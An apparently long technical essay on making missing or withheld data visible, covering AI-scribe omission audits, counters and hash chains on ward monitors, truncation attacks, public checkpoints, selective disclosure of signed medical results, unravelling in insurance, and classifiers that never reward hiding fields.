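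*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained models to diagnose chest X-rays and varied the share of women in the training set. The models did consistently worse on whichever sex was under-represented. Even when a quarter of the images came from that sex, average performance on it was lower than with a balanced set. Signatures would not have revealed the imbalance, because every image was genuine, but counting the men and women would have.

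Signing cannot and should not prevent patients from opting out, but an attacker can use lawful opt-outs to explain missing records. If 900 arrhythmia records disappear from the ward's dataset, an insider can say that the patients opted out, and a hospital without an authenticated list of opt-outs will struggle to prove otherwise.

### Facts missing from clinical notes

Information can also be lost before anyone signs a record. Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often check the drafts with a second language model that reads the transcript and the note to look for problems.

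Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these reviewing models notice what is missing. They used simulated consultations so that they could control the errors, and prepared accurate notes from the transcripts. They then made copies with one error each, removing a fact from 293 and adding or changing one in 202. A model passed if it rated the flawed copy below the accurate one, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

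| Reviewer | Added or altered facts | Omitted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simple designs, same model | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Reviewer already in commercial use | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Two of the eight designs, different model family | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |

In practice, a reviewer sees only one version of a note, which makes omissions harder to detect. Given single notes, the design that had done best of the eight on the paired test flagged 8.3% of those with omissions and 6.5% of the accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking the model to check for completeness, or asking it eight times, helped little.

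Changing the task helped more. When the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions performed poorly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

These results call for some caution because the lead author works at Composo, which makes the commercial reviewer in the table, though that reviewer did badly on omissions. The altered notes were also made in an earlier round than most of the notes with omissions, but the difference between the two kinds of error grew slightly when Fox and colleagues used only the newer omissions. People may not share this weakness with omissions. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions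 about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

If a doctor signs a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy, the signature will still be valid, and a model trained on the note will learn that the patient has no recorded allergy. Also signing a recording of the consultation and linking it to the note would preserve a trustworthy source for a list of facts, but someone would still have to check the note against that list.

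## Making missing records visible

People found the gaps in the air-quality readings and the antidepressant trials by comparing the records with a schedule or a register. A sensor network can produce data that allows the same kind of check. On the ward, the monitors number their records, chain them together, and report on schedule even when they have nothing to report. The hospital then publishes regular checkpoints and keeps a list of every monitor that should be reporting. Each of these five steps catches deletions that the earlier ones miss.

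### Counters and hash chains

Each monitor numbers its records consecutively and includes the number in what it signs. If the hospital receives records 1 to 212 and 216 to 500 from monitor 7, it knows that exactly three are missing. An attacker cannot hide the gap by renumbering the other records, because that would invalidate their signatures. The hospital needs the number of missing records to limit the possible error.

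The counter must never go down, even when someone unplugs the monitor. If a restart set it back to 1, nobody could tell how many records the monitor had signed before. It must also be large enough not to run out. On the ETH Zurich chip, which signs a block every 10.24 seconds, an 8-bit counter would run out after about 44 minutes, while a 32-bit counter would last nearly 1,400 years. Designers do overlook this limit. RPKI, the system of signed files that helps internet networks check who may announce which addresses, numbers its lists of files, but its standard had no rule for what to do when the number reached its maximum. *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Manifest Number Handling* (Harrison, Michaelson and Snijders, 2026) added one.

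In a *hash chain*, each record also contains the hash of the one before. A chain without a counter would show a break between records 212 and 216 but not how many records were missing. It would, however, let the hospital detect substitutes for the missing records. If someone later produces a record 215, the hospital can hash it and compare the result with the hash inside record 216. Even a substitute signed with monitor 7's stolen key would fail this check, because its hash would not match.

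The ETH Zurich chip builds such a chain in hardware and sets a flag to 1 in the first block after each restart. That block holds a time token instead of a previous hash, so it is not linked to anything recorded before the restart.

An attacker can still delete a whole recording without being detected. Suppose the chip makes three recordings of 100 blocks each, restarting before each one, and an attacker deletes the second. The remaining two both start with a flag of 1 and a fresh token, and all their links are intact. The flags show that the chip restarted, but not how often or how much it signed in between. A counter that kept its value across restarts would expose the deletion, because the first recording would end at 100 and the third would start at 201.

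Cardes and colleagues describe the flag as a compromise and want production chips to use a tamper-resistant counter or other hardware that tracks time. They also say a user could prove that a device made no recording between two others, but the prototype can support that only within a single unbroken recording.

### Truncation attacks

Now suppose monitor 7's file stops at record 460. The numbers run from 1 to 460 without a gap and every link is correct. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, named the deletion of records from the end of a log a *truncation attack*. They were writing about computer logs, where an intruder wants to delete the newest entries because those record the break-in.

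Some earlier logging schemes already protected old entries from an intruder who steals the key. The device authenticates entry L_i with key A_i, uses a one-way function to turn A_i into A_(i+1), and erases A_i. An intruder who steals the current key cannot compute earlier keys, so they cannot rewrite earlier entries, but they can still delete those entries, starting from the end of the log.

Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep one running tag for the whole log:

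μ_i = H(μ_(i−1) ‖ MAC(A_i, L_i))

Here H is a hash function and MAC produces a message authentication code. Each new tag overwrites the previous one, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the tag μ_500. To pass off the first 460 entries as the whole log, they would need μ_460, which the device has erased along with the keys used to compute it.

This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the old tag. The ward's monitors send each record with its own signature, so anyone on the network can collect what they need to present records 1 to 460 as a valid set. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) still lists truncation as a threat to any system that outputs readable logs with unencrypted tags. For sensors that transmit as they record, detecting the missing 40 records requires other evidence.

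Truncation also happens by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that decides whether AI agents may take actions and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one test, he set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk was complete, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven confirmed entries disappeared, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed verification. When the database waited until each entry was on disk before confirming it, no entries were lost in five runs.

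Shaw found the losses because his test program kept its own list of the answers it had received. The monitors could likewise keep each record until the hospital's server confirms that it is on disk.

### Reporting when there is nothing to report

Truncation is detectable on the ward because 500 hours should produce 500 records. A motion-triggered camera has no such schedule. Ma and Tsudik considered making devices write entries at a fixed rate, but objected that most events are unevenly spaced and that this would waste the machine's capacity.

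A less demanding solution is to let the camera take pictures at any time and have it send a short signed status message, or *heartbeat*, every hour. The message contains the device's identity, the time, and the number and hash of its latest record. If the one o'clock message gives the latest image as number 43 and the dataset ends at 40, three images are missing. If it gives 40, the camera had taken no more pictures by then.

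An attacker can delete status messages too. But to hide the removal of the last three images, they would have to delete every later message, and the hospital would notice that messages had stopped arriving. It would not know how many images it had lost during that period. More frequent messages shorten that period but use more battery power, which matters for a gauge in a remote river.

### Checkpoints in a public log

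An intruder who controls the hospital's file store can delete records and status messages together, and a later user of the dataset may never know that either existed. A *checkpoint* puts the count somewhere the intruder cannot change it. Every 24 hours, the hospital publishes the number and hash of each monitor's latest record. The last routine checkpoint before hour 500 comes at hour 480 and shows that monitor 7 had signed 480 records. Anyone who receives only 460 knows that at least 20 are missing. Another 20 missing records came after the checkpoint, so they can be detected only from the schedule or a final checkpoint at hour 500.

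Checkpoints belong in an *append-only log*, where people can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The log is a growing Merkle tree. Each time the operator publishes a new root, it supplies a short proof that the new tree contains all the old entries in the same order. Users should compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator might show different people different versions of the log.

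A hospital can base such a log on an existing design. Browsers and website operators already rely on public logs of website certificates, and *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) describes a standard design for logs of signed statements about goods and software. This design should also suit checkpoints, since a checkpoint is a signed statement about a dataset.

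Some devices produce far more records than a heart monitor and have unreliable connections. For these devices, *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) proposes a trusted *log notary*, such as the manufacturer or a regulator. The device sends the notary the hash and time of each entry but keeps the entry itself. Once an hour, the notary builds a hash tree and publishes its root.

In this tree, an entry's time determines its position. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so 22 bits are enough to give each millisecond its own leaf, and most leaves stay empty. The notary stores a little extra information about each short slice of the hour and discards the rest of the tree. If the device's log later fails to match the root, this information shows which slice somebody changed, to within a second. It takes up about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, regardless of the number of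 entries. That is very little for a busy machine, but a device that logs one record an hour would need only a single hash.

Other devices can also keep evidence. If an infusion pump exchanges data with monitor 7, the pump can store the monitor's log entry with a receipt, a short list of hashes that connects the entry to the published root. If somebody later wipes the monitor's log, the pump still has proof that the entry existed. But the notary can protect only entries that reach it, and everyone has to trust it to include them.

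### A list of devices that should report

If the attacker withholds everything from monitor 7, the hospital receives nineteen complete sequences. Their counters, links and status messages are all in order, and none refers to monitor 7. The hospital can detect the loss only by checking what it received against a list of all twenty monitors. A checkpoint that names every monitor already contains such a list, but one that gives only a combined root does not.

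The register that links public keys to devices can serve as the list if it also gives each monitor's start date, schedule and retirement date. The hospital should publish it before recording begins. Otherwise an insider could remove monitor 7 from both the list and the dataset.

Ma and Tsudik use the same idea for logs. Before a device goes into service, it registers its new log with a trusted server, so an intruder cannot delete the log and claim it never existed. When the log ends, the device signs a closing entry and erases its key. A log without a closing entry may have stopped because someone interfered.

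Trial registration makes missing records visible in medical research. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before the first patient joins, with the planned number of patients and the main result they intend to measure. Because nobody yet knows whether the drug works, researchers can't register only the successes. If no results appear years later, readers know that a trial is missing, though somebody still has to ask what it found. A sensor register also needs to be drawn up before recording starts, since a list made afterwards could leave out inconvenient devices.

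RPKI already combines several of these measures. *Manifests for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, by Austein, Huston and colleagues, describes how each authority signs a *manifest*, which lists the name and hash of every file that should be in the authority's directory. The manifest also includes a number that increases by one with each new manifest, and the date when the next one is due. The authority must issue a new manifest by that date even if nothing has changed.

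A user can therefore tell when a file or manifest is missing, or when an authority has stopped publishing. But because the authority writes its own list, the manifest can reveal deletions by others but not what the authority chose to leave out. On the ward, someone other than the person who assembles the dataset should sign the device list.

The table shows what each measure reveals about monitor 7.

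| What the hospital receives | What exposes the loss | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1–212 and 216–500 | Counter | 3 records are missing |
| Records 1–460 | Checkpoint at hour 480 | At least 20 are missing |
| Records 1–460 | Hourly schedule | 40 are missing |
| Nothing | Device list and schedule | 500 are missing |
| Records 1–460, because someone unplugged the monitor | Schedule or missing status messages | Nobody observed the patient for 40 hours |

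### Proving that a search returned everything

A researcher may want only part of an archive, such as every record with a heart rate of at least 140. The counter numbers then skip wherever a record does not match, so the researcher could not tell from them whether the archive had also dropped a few matching records.

In the standard solution, the data's owner sorts the records by heart rate, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list and signs the root. The archive then returns the matching records together with the next one below them, say at 139, and proves that they are consecutive in the tree. If it left out a record at 143, the records on either side would not be adjacent and the proof would fail. The record at 139 shows that no matches are missing from the low end of the results.

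That extra record can expose private information. Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, give the example of a personnel file with salaries of 2,000, 3,500, 8,010, 12,100 and 25,000. A junior member of staff is allowed to see only salaries below 9,000. To prove that the first three records are the complete answer, the older method has to show the fourth, 12,100, which is above that limit.

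Their own scheme proves that the next salary is over the limit without revealing it. A simplified version counts with hashes. The owner takes a secret random number x, hashes it s times, where s is the salary, and signs the result c:

c = H^s(x)

To prove that s is at least 9,000, the archive reveals y = H^(s−9000)(x). The user hashes y another 9,000 times and checks that the result is c. If s were below 9,000, the archive would have to run the hash function backwards to find a suitable y. The user learns that the salary is at least 9,000 but not the exact amount.

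*PoneglyphDB* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to arbitrary queries in SQL, the usual database language. It uses zero-knowledge proofs that any number of people can check without contacting the archive. The user also has to know that the archive searched the right database, which a published checkpoint can establish. As with any commitment, the proof cannot show whether records were removed before the owner signed.

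Planted records offer a cheaper check that gives less certainty. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *VeriX-Anon*, consider an organisation that sends its data to a cloud company for anonymisation and wants to know whether the company processed all of it. The organisation adds artificial records and disguised duplicates, then checks whether they come back. If the company drops a share d of the records at random, all k planted records survive with probability

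(1 − d)^k

When d is 5%, four planted records all survive about 81% of the time, while 160 all survive less than 0.1% of the time. The four-record figure is close to the worst case Daga and Ramu report, which is 82% for a dataset so unbalanced that their method produced only four artificial records. The duplicates made up for this weakness in every test. However, an attacker on the ward would be more selective and might delete only arrhythmias. The hospital would then need to plant arrhythmia records and remove them again before training.

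### IoT Notary and lawful deletion

Sometimes an operator has to delete data and then prove that it deleted nothing else. *IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem at the University of California, Irvine, where a location service collects Wi-Fi connection records through a system that manages 490 access points. Users who opt out want proof that the service has not kept their data, while those who stay in may want proof that it has not lost any.

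The system passes every reading through an *enclave*, a protected part of a processor that the service's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave divides the readings into chunks and builds a hash chain within each one. It also gives each chunk a random string. When it signs a chunk, it combines the chunk's last hash with three of these strings:

seal = Sign(h_n ⊕ g_previous ⊕ g_this ⊕ g_next)

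The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which combines inputs bit by bit, so changing any one input changes the result. An auditor can check one day's chunk without downloading years of data, and can still detect that someone has removed a neighbouring chunk and its string. If someone cuts off the end of the log, the last remaining seal depends on a string from the next chunk, so the operator has to produce that chunk or explain why it does not exist yet. The secure logs took 21% more storage than the plain data.

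When a user has opted out, the enclave deletes the identity of the user's device and puts a marker in the chain, consisting of the access point, a zero and the time:

h_i = H(access point ‖ 0 ‖ time ‖ h_(i−1))

The operator cannot forge such a marker to excuse other deletions, because only the enclave can sign the seal. To save space, however, the enclave writes one marker for each run of consecutive deleted readings. This protects privacy, but anyone training a model on the data cannot tell how many readings a marker replaces. Markers in a training set therefore need to include a count.

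The design relies on honest access points and on the enclave keeping its key secret. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can extract secrets from such enclaves by observing the processor's behaviour, but they leave these attacks out of their analysis.

On the ward, patients may opt out after the monitors have signed their records. The hospital can prepare for this by having each monitor hash the content separately:

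hash_n = H(H(data_n ‖ random_n) ‖ hash_(n−1) ‖ n)

To delete record 213, the hospital erases the data and the random number but keeps the inner hash, so a verifier can still check the chain before and after the deleted record. The ETH Zurich chip hashes the data and the link in one step, so a verifier would need the deleted data to check that block 213 followed block 212. After the deletion, a privacy officer signs a marker stating that the hospital removed record 213 on a certain date after a valid request. If 900 arrhythmia records are missing and the officer has signed 40 markers, opt-outs account for at most 40 of the missing records.

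The random number protects records that are easy to guess. A record with only a heart rate and a label has perhaps 500 possible contents, and without the random number anyone could hash all 500 to find the match. Even with this protection, the marker shows that somebody who used monitor 7 at hour 213 asked for deletion, and a colleague with the bed list could work out who it was. Publishing one count per ward per week would hide this better, but the hospital would have to let an auditor match the counts to individual gaps.

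If one access point's log is much shorter than the others, opt-outs have probably affected its readings. To hide this, IoT Notary can add dummy hashes that make the logs equally long, and it records the number of dummies under the seal.

### What a gap cannot show

A gap shows that records are missing but not why. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes intruders who change a log and then crash the computer, so that the damage looks like an ordinary loss of unsaved entries. On the ward, either a failed disk or a careful attacker could leave monitor 7 without records 213 to 215.

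False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Security keys, small devices for logging in to websites, include a counter in each signature. If the counter fails to rise, somebody may have cloned the key. Langley (2017) predicted that faulty memory in ordinary keys would cause enough false alarms to hide real cloning. ImperialViolet's *signature counters* (2023), a blog post, notes that the few websites that checked the counter treated a bad value as a temporary error, and its author had never heard of a counter catching an attack.

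A counter also cannot reveal readings that the sensor never took. If an agency switches off its air monitor before a smoggy day, the first reading after it is switched back on has the next number, so the chain is unbroken. Only the schedule or a missing status message will show that the monitor was off. If somebody covers the monitor's inlet but leaves it running, the record has no gap.

Counters can also reveal how much someone uses a device. If a home camera's owner shares image 300 on Monday and image 420 on Friday, the recipient knows that the camera took 119 others in between. A counter can also help websites recognise the same user. Langley's security key used one counter for every website, which stood at 1,838. Two websites that saw 1,838 and 1,839 a minute apart could guess that they had the same visitor. Separate counters for each recipient would prevent this, but they need more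 storage.

Cardes and colleagues suggest that devices could change identity from time to time to hide patterns of use. That would make a device list much harder to maintain, since a user could not easily tell a renamed monitor from a missing one. A private register linking old and new identities would let an auditor check without making the links public. Sensors that record at a fixed rate, like those on the ward, avoid most of the problem because everyone knows how many records they should produce.

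### Acting on a gap

The hospital should first try to recover the records, perhaps from monitor 7's own memory or a backup. The chain makes this safe even if the source is untrustworthy, because record 216 fixes the hash of 215, which fixes the hash of 214, which fixes the hash of 213. The hospital should keep a note of every gap, including those it has repaired, because someone may have deleted the records on purpose. ImperialViolet makes a similar point about security keys, where merely rejecting a bad counter value achieves nothing because the attacker will raise the counter and try again.

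If it cannot recover the records, it should look for an explanation that predates the discovery, such as a deletion marker or a maintenance entry in the public log. It should also check what was happening during the gap. A three-hour gap is more worrying if a patient collapsed during it than if the night was quiet. A monitor that often fails at such times should be treated with suspicion, as were the air monitors that stopped reporting around pollution alerts.

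The next step is to calculate how much the missing records could matter. Suppose arrhythmias make up 10% of the records that arrived. The true rate then lies within these limits:

| Missing records | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 40 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 14.5% |

Three missing records hardly affect the rate, but they could change the model's answer for one patient, so the hospital should check whether its certified predictions allow for three removals. When the result depends on rare events, the hospital should reject a source that has neither a counter nor a schedule, because the hospital can't set a useful upper limit without a count of the missing records.

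RPKI has a stricter rule. If even one listed file is missing, the user treats the whole download as failed, keeps using the last complete copy, warns a human operator and tries again later. This suits data that people can download again. But a hospital that followed the rule literally could never train on a dataset with one permanently lost record, and anyone able to delete a file could stop the training. The hospital could still use its last complete dataset while it investigates.

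Rejecting all of monitor 7's records makes sense if its gaps recur without explanation or are too large for the intended use. The hospital should set these limits before it sees the data, so that nobody can adjust them to exclude inconvenient records. It should also consider how many genuine records it would lose. Rejecting monitor 7 over three missing records would discard 497 genuine ones, so an attacker could get those 497 removed by deleting only three.

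## When the data holder chooses what to show

A patient with a folder of signed test results applies for health insurance. She shows the insurer a normal blood sugar result and withholds an abnormal heart trace. The signature verifies, nobody has stolen a key or broken into a file store, and she may have every right to keep the trace private. But the insurer's records, though genuine, were chosen by someone who benefits from the choice.

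*Selective disclosure* means showing some signed data, with proof that it is genuine, and withholding the rest. It lets a patient decide whether to share each result knowing what it contains, whereas a patient who opts out of a research dataset usually does so without looking at each record.

### Signing fields so that the holder can hide them

An ordinary signature covers a whole document, so it stops verifying if the patient blacks out a line. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out an internet standard that avoids this problem. In the standard's terms, the hospital is the *issuer*, the patient is the *holder* and the insurer is the *verifier*.

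1. For each field, the hospital picks a random number called a *salt*, joins it to the field's name and value, and hashes the result.
2. It puts the hashes into a document in shuffled order and signs the document.
3. It gives the patient the signed document and, separately, the salt, name and value of every field.
4. The patient sends the insurer the signed document, with the salts, names and values of only the fields she wants to show.
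5. The insurer checks the hospital's signature, hashes each field it has received, and looks for that hash in the document.

If the patient changes a value, its hash no longer matches any hash in the document. The salt, like the random number in the ward's deletable records, stops the insurer from guessing hidden values.

The hospital decides which fields the patient can hide. Under the standard, fields that verifiers need to judge whether the document is valid, such as an expiry date, must stay visible. The hospital could also keep the date of each test visible, so that nobody can pass off a five-year-old result as recent. Patients can hide only whole fields, so if the hospital puts an entire clinical note into one field, the patient has to show all of it or none. *Lightweight Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Documents on Blockchain* (Saito and Watanabe, 2021) acknowledges the same limit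 in a similar design.

The hospital's signature does not protect the patient's selection. An insurance broker who forwards her documents could remove some of the favourable results, and the rest would still verify. To prevent this, the standard has an option called *key binding*, in which the patient signs her exact selection together with a fresh number, normally supplied by the insurer. The insurer then knows that nobody changed the selection on the way, but not what the patient herself left out.

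### What the insurer learns about hidden fields

The insurer can't see the names or values of hidden fields, but it can count hashes. If the document contains eight hashes and the patient shows five fields, she is hiding at most three. Fujie and Suzuki (2026), in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*, cite a warning by Buldini and colleagues that the number and position of hidden fields may allow inferences about them.

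The hospital can obscure the number of fields by adding *decoys*, which are hashes of random numbers that don't correspond to any field. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys when a field exists only for some people. If only patients who took an HIV test had a ninth hash, that hash would reveal that they took it, even with the result hidden. Adding a decoy to everyone else's document prevents this.

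Under the standard, verifying software drops hidden list entries and passes on a shorter list. If a patient's monthly blood pressures are 128, 165 and 131 and she hides the second, the next program receives 128 and 131, with no sign of a gap. Anyone assembling a training set should therefore record the number of unmatched hashes before the software drops the hidden entries. If the hospital uses decoys, that number is only an upper limit on how many values are missing.

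Counting also works only within one document. The hospital could instead issue each result as a separate document, which Flamini and colleagues call an *atomic credential*. The patient could then withhold a whole document, and the insurer would have nothing to count.

Other information can leak even if the patient shows no fields. The signature and hashes are the same each time she uses the document, so two insurers who compare files can tell they have dealt with the same person. The hospital can prevent this by giving her a batch of copies with different salts, but an insurer that sends its copy back to the hospital can still identify her. The issuer's name can also reveal something about her, and Fett and colleagues give the example of a vaccination record from a drug rehabilitation centre.

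### Proofs about hidden values

With some signature schemes, the patient can prove a statement about a result without showing it. Flamini and colleagues describe several, including the CL and BBS schemes. The hospital signs all the fields with a single signature, which the patient never shares. For each application, she sends a new zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid signature covering both the fields she shows and those she hides. Two insurers then can't link her applications unless the visible fields identify her.

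Such schemes can also support proofs that a hidden blood sugar value is below some limit, or that two documents contain the same hidden patient number. The schemes may still reveal the number of fields. In the BBS construction that Flamini and colleagues describe, the proof contains one number for each hidden field.

The choice between the two approaches depends more on standards and on how long the documents must last than on speed. A review cited by Fujie and Suzuki found that verification took about 12 milliseconds for BBS+, a variant of BBS, and under 10 for a salted-hash document with two fields shown. EU rules require European identity wallets to support two formats, both based on salted hashes. A salted-hash document can also use any signature scheme, including ML-DSA, whereas CL and BBS rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break.

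A hospital using salted hashes can imitate some of these proofs by signing extra yes-or-no fields, such as "blood sugar below the limit". This works only for limits the hospital thought of in advance.

### Why silence can reveal a result

Hiding a test result does not always keep it private, because an insurer can draw conclusions from the refusal to show it. Suppose 100 people apply for insurance, and the insurer knows they have all taken a test that predicts their yearly claims. The test predicts $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500, with twenty people at each level. The insurer charges each person what it expects them to claim.

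If nobody shows a result, everyone pays the average, $300. The people at $100 and $200 can pay less by showing theirs. Those who are still silent then cost $400 on average, so the people at $300 show theirs too. That raises the average to $450, and the people at $400 follow. Only the $500 group is left, so the insurer can infer that anyone who doesn't show a result belongs to it.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as *unravelling*, in 1981. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), it requires that showing evidence costs nothing and that the receiver knows the sender has it. The evidence must also be believable. If applicants could invent their results, the insurer would ignore all of them and would learn little from an applicant's silence. Signing the results makes the good ones credible, which puts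 more pressure on people with bad ones. A proof that a hidden value is below a limit has a similar effect, because the insurer can ask why an applicant hasn't supplied one.

Even a modest cost stops the process early. If showing a result costs an applicant $60 in fees, time or lost privacy, applicants who would pay $400 if they showed their results stay silent and pay $450, because disclosure would save them only $50.

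The same paper applies this logic to the age of an observation. If the measured quantity tends to drift back towards its average, a fresh reading is worth much more than an old one, but two very old readings are worth almost the same. So if certifying a reading's age costs anything at all, the holders of the oldest readings stay silent.

### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

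Suppose now that only fifty of the 100 applicants have had the test, ten at each level, and that the other fifty would also cost $300 on average. Nobody can prove that they have not been tested. The people at $100, $200 and $300 show their results. The twenty at $400 and $500 keep quiet and blend in with the fifty untested people, so the insurer charges all seventy

(50 × $300 + 10 × $400 + 10 × $500) / 70 ≈ $343

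Nobody has a reason to switch between showing and hiding, because a person who costs the insurer $300 would pay more by hiding and a person who costs $400 would pay more by showing. The insurer breaks even, but untested people pay $43 more than their average cost, while people who cost $500 pay $157 less than that.

If the insurer trains a model on the thirty results it received, the model will estimate that tested people cost $200 on average, when the true average for all fifty is $300.

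Decoys deliberately create the uncertainty that Dye describes. If the insurer can see that a patient is hiding an HIV result, unravelling puts pressure on her to show it. If every document has the same number of hashes, her silence reveals less. A hospital that wants patients to have a real choice should therefore make hidden fields indistinguishable from absent ones. Someone buying sensor data wants to be able to detect missing records, and should ask for counters that show how many exist.

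*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a related trick with investment records. If investors don't know when a fund started trading privately, its manager can hide bad early returns by presenting a record that starts later. A data seller could do the same by claiming that a sensor entered service after its worst months.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that uncertainty about whether evidence exists does not always lead to strategic withholding. Full disclosure can also be stable in these models if receivers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. In the insurance example, the insurer would then charge every silent applicant $500. The tested people at $400 would show their results, but the fifty untested people would pay $200 more than their average cost.

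### Receivers who are not sceptical enough

In practice, people often don't assume that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple game where senders had private information and could choose to reveal it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

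In the example where everyone has been tested, an insurer that assumes people who withhold their results have average costs charges them $300 when they cost $450, and loses $150 on each. It would eventually notice because it pays their claims. Someone who trains a model on volunteered records may never find out what people withheld, and so may never see a reason to be more careful.

A classifier can have the same weakness built in. A common method fills in a missing value with the average of the known ones. An applicant with a worse-than-average result can then improve their chances by hiding it.

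### Classifiers that never reward hiding

In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) designed classifiers that remove this incentive. Their example is a US college that accepts scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better score, and the college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took only one. If every applicant had taken both, the college could reject anyone who left a score out.

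In the example, each score is either high or low. The college would ideally accept people with a high SAT score, whatever their ACT result, and people who took only the ACT and scored high. But if it accepts a high ACT score on its own, applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score will withhold the SAT score and get in too. With the probabilities in the example, the best rule is to accept only people who show a high SAT score. This rule rejects good applicants who took only the ACT, because the college can't distinguish them from applicants hiding a low SAT score.

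Write f(x) = 1 if the classifier accepts an applicant who shows the record x, and 0 if it rejects them. The classifier is *truthful* if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

whenever x′ is the record x with some fields hidden. Showing everything is then always at least as good as hiding something. Restricting the search to truthful classifiers costs nothing once applicants behave strategically. For any other classifier, there is a truthful one that accepts exactly the people who would have got in by hiding the right fields.

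Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove that every truthful classifier consists of one or more tests, each of which uses a fixed set of fields and fails anyone who leaves any of them out. An applicant gets in by passing any one of the tests. The researchers offer three ways to build such a classifier.

*MINCUT* adds up the mistakes that would follow from accepting or rejecting each possible record. It then chooses which records to accept so that the total is as small as possible, under the condition that it never rejects a record while accepting a version of it with fields hidden. This gives the best possible classifier if the college knows exactly how common each kind of applicant is. With many fields, however, most combinations never occur in the training data, so the method has little data to work from.

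*Hill-climbing* starts with several ordinary classifiers, each using a different set of fields. It retrains them in turn, each on the people all the others reject, and stops when the combined classifier no longer improves.

*Incentive-compatible logistic regression* adds up a weighted score across all the fields and accepts anyone above a threshold. It keeps every value and weight at zero or above and counts a hidden field as zero, so hiding a field can never raise the score. If a high value is a bad sign, as with blood pressure, the designer can add a reversed version, such as 250 minus the reading. Sorting the values into ranges, each with its own weight, usually worked better in the experiments.

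### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

Krishnaswamy and colleagues used credit applications from four countries. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and removed 20% of the values at random to represent information that people really didn't have. The table compares incentive-compatible logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression that fills gaps with typical values. Both methods used all the fields, with numbers grouped into ranges.

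| Applications | Truthful method | Ordinary method, nobody hides anything | Ordinary method, applicants hide what hurts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.5% | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| Germany | 65.3% | 65.9% | 55.4% |
| Poland | 77.3% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| Taiwan | 66.7% | 69.7% | 50.1% |

The truthful method scores 0.4 to 3 percentage points lower than the ordinary method when all applicants are honest, but 8 to 27 points higher when applicants hide unfavourable values. With those values hidden, the ordinary method did no better than guessing on the Polish and Taiwanese data.

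When the classifiers could use only four fields, hill-climbing was the most consistent of the three new methods, scoring 0.4 to 5.5 points below the ordinary method on honest applicants. MINCUT did well with four fields sorted into ranges, but with all the fields its accuracy was only 50% to 55%. Another standard approach trains a separate model for each combination of available fields. Its accuracy on the Australian data fell from 80.8% to 54.5% because applicants could choose whichever model suited them.

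Sometimes the ordinary method needed no changes. On the Australian data with four fields, it lost only half a point when applicants hid values strategically, because it filled the gaps with typical values that counted against them. Before replacing a classifier, an insurer could check whether its rule for missing values already has this effect.

All the hiding was simulated, with applicants who knew the classifier and always made the best choice about what to hide. The gaps in the data were also random, whereas people who lack a credit history or a medical test may differ from those who have one. A more serious limit for defending against poisoning is that the methods need training data that nobody has filtered to hide something. They protect a classifier only from people who hide fields when they apply. An insurer could meet this requirement by testing a random sample of people and keeping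 every result.

### Rules that use only positive evidence

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, reaches a similar condition by studying how software decides whether one program may continue a task that another began. His rules join required facts with "and" and "or", but never use "not".

He assumes that evidence is *sound*, so that it supports only true facts, and *monotone*, so that adding evidence never removes support for a fact. If E is a smaller body of evidence and E′ a larger one that contains it, then

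E supports a fact ⇒ E′ supports it too

The same holds for any combination of facts joined by "and" and "or". If the evidence someone shows is enough for admission, the full evidence would be too, so withholding evidence can't get anyone in who would otherwise be refused.

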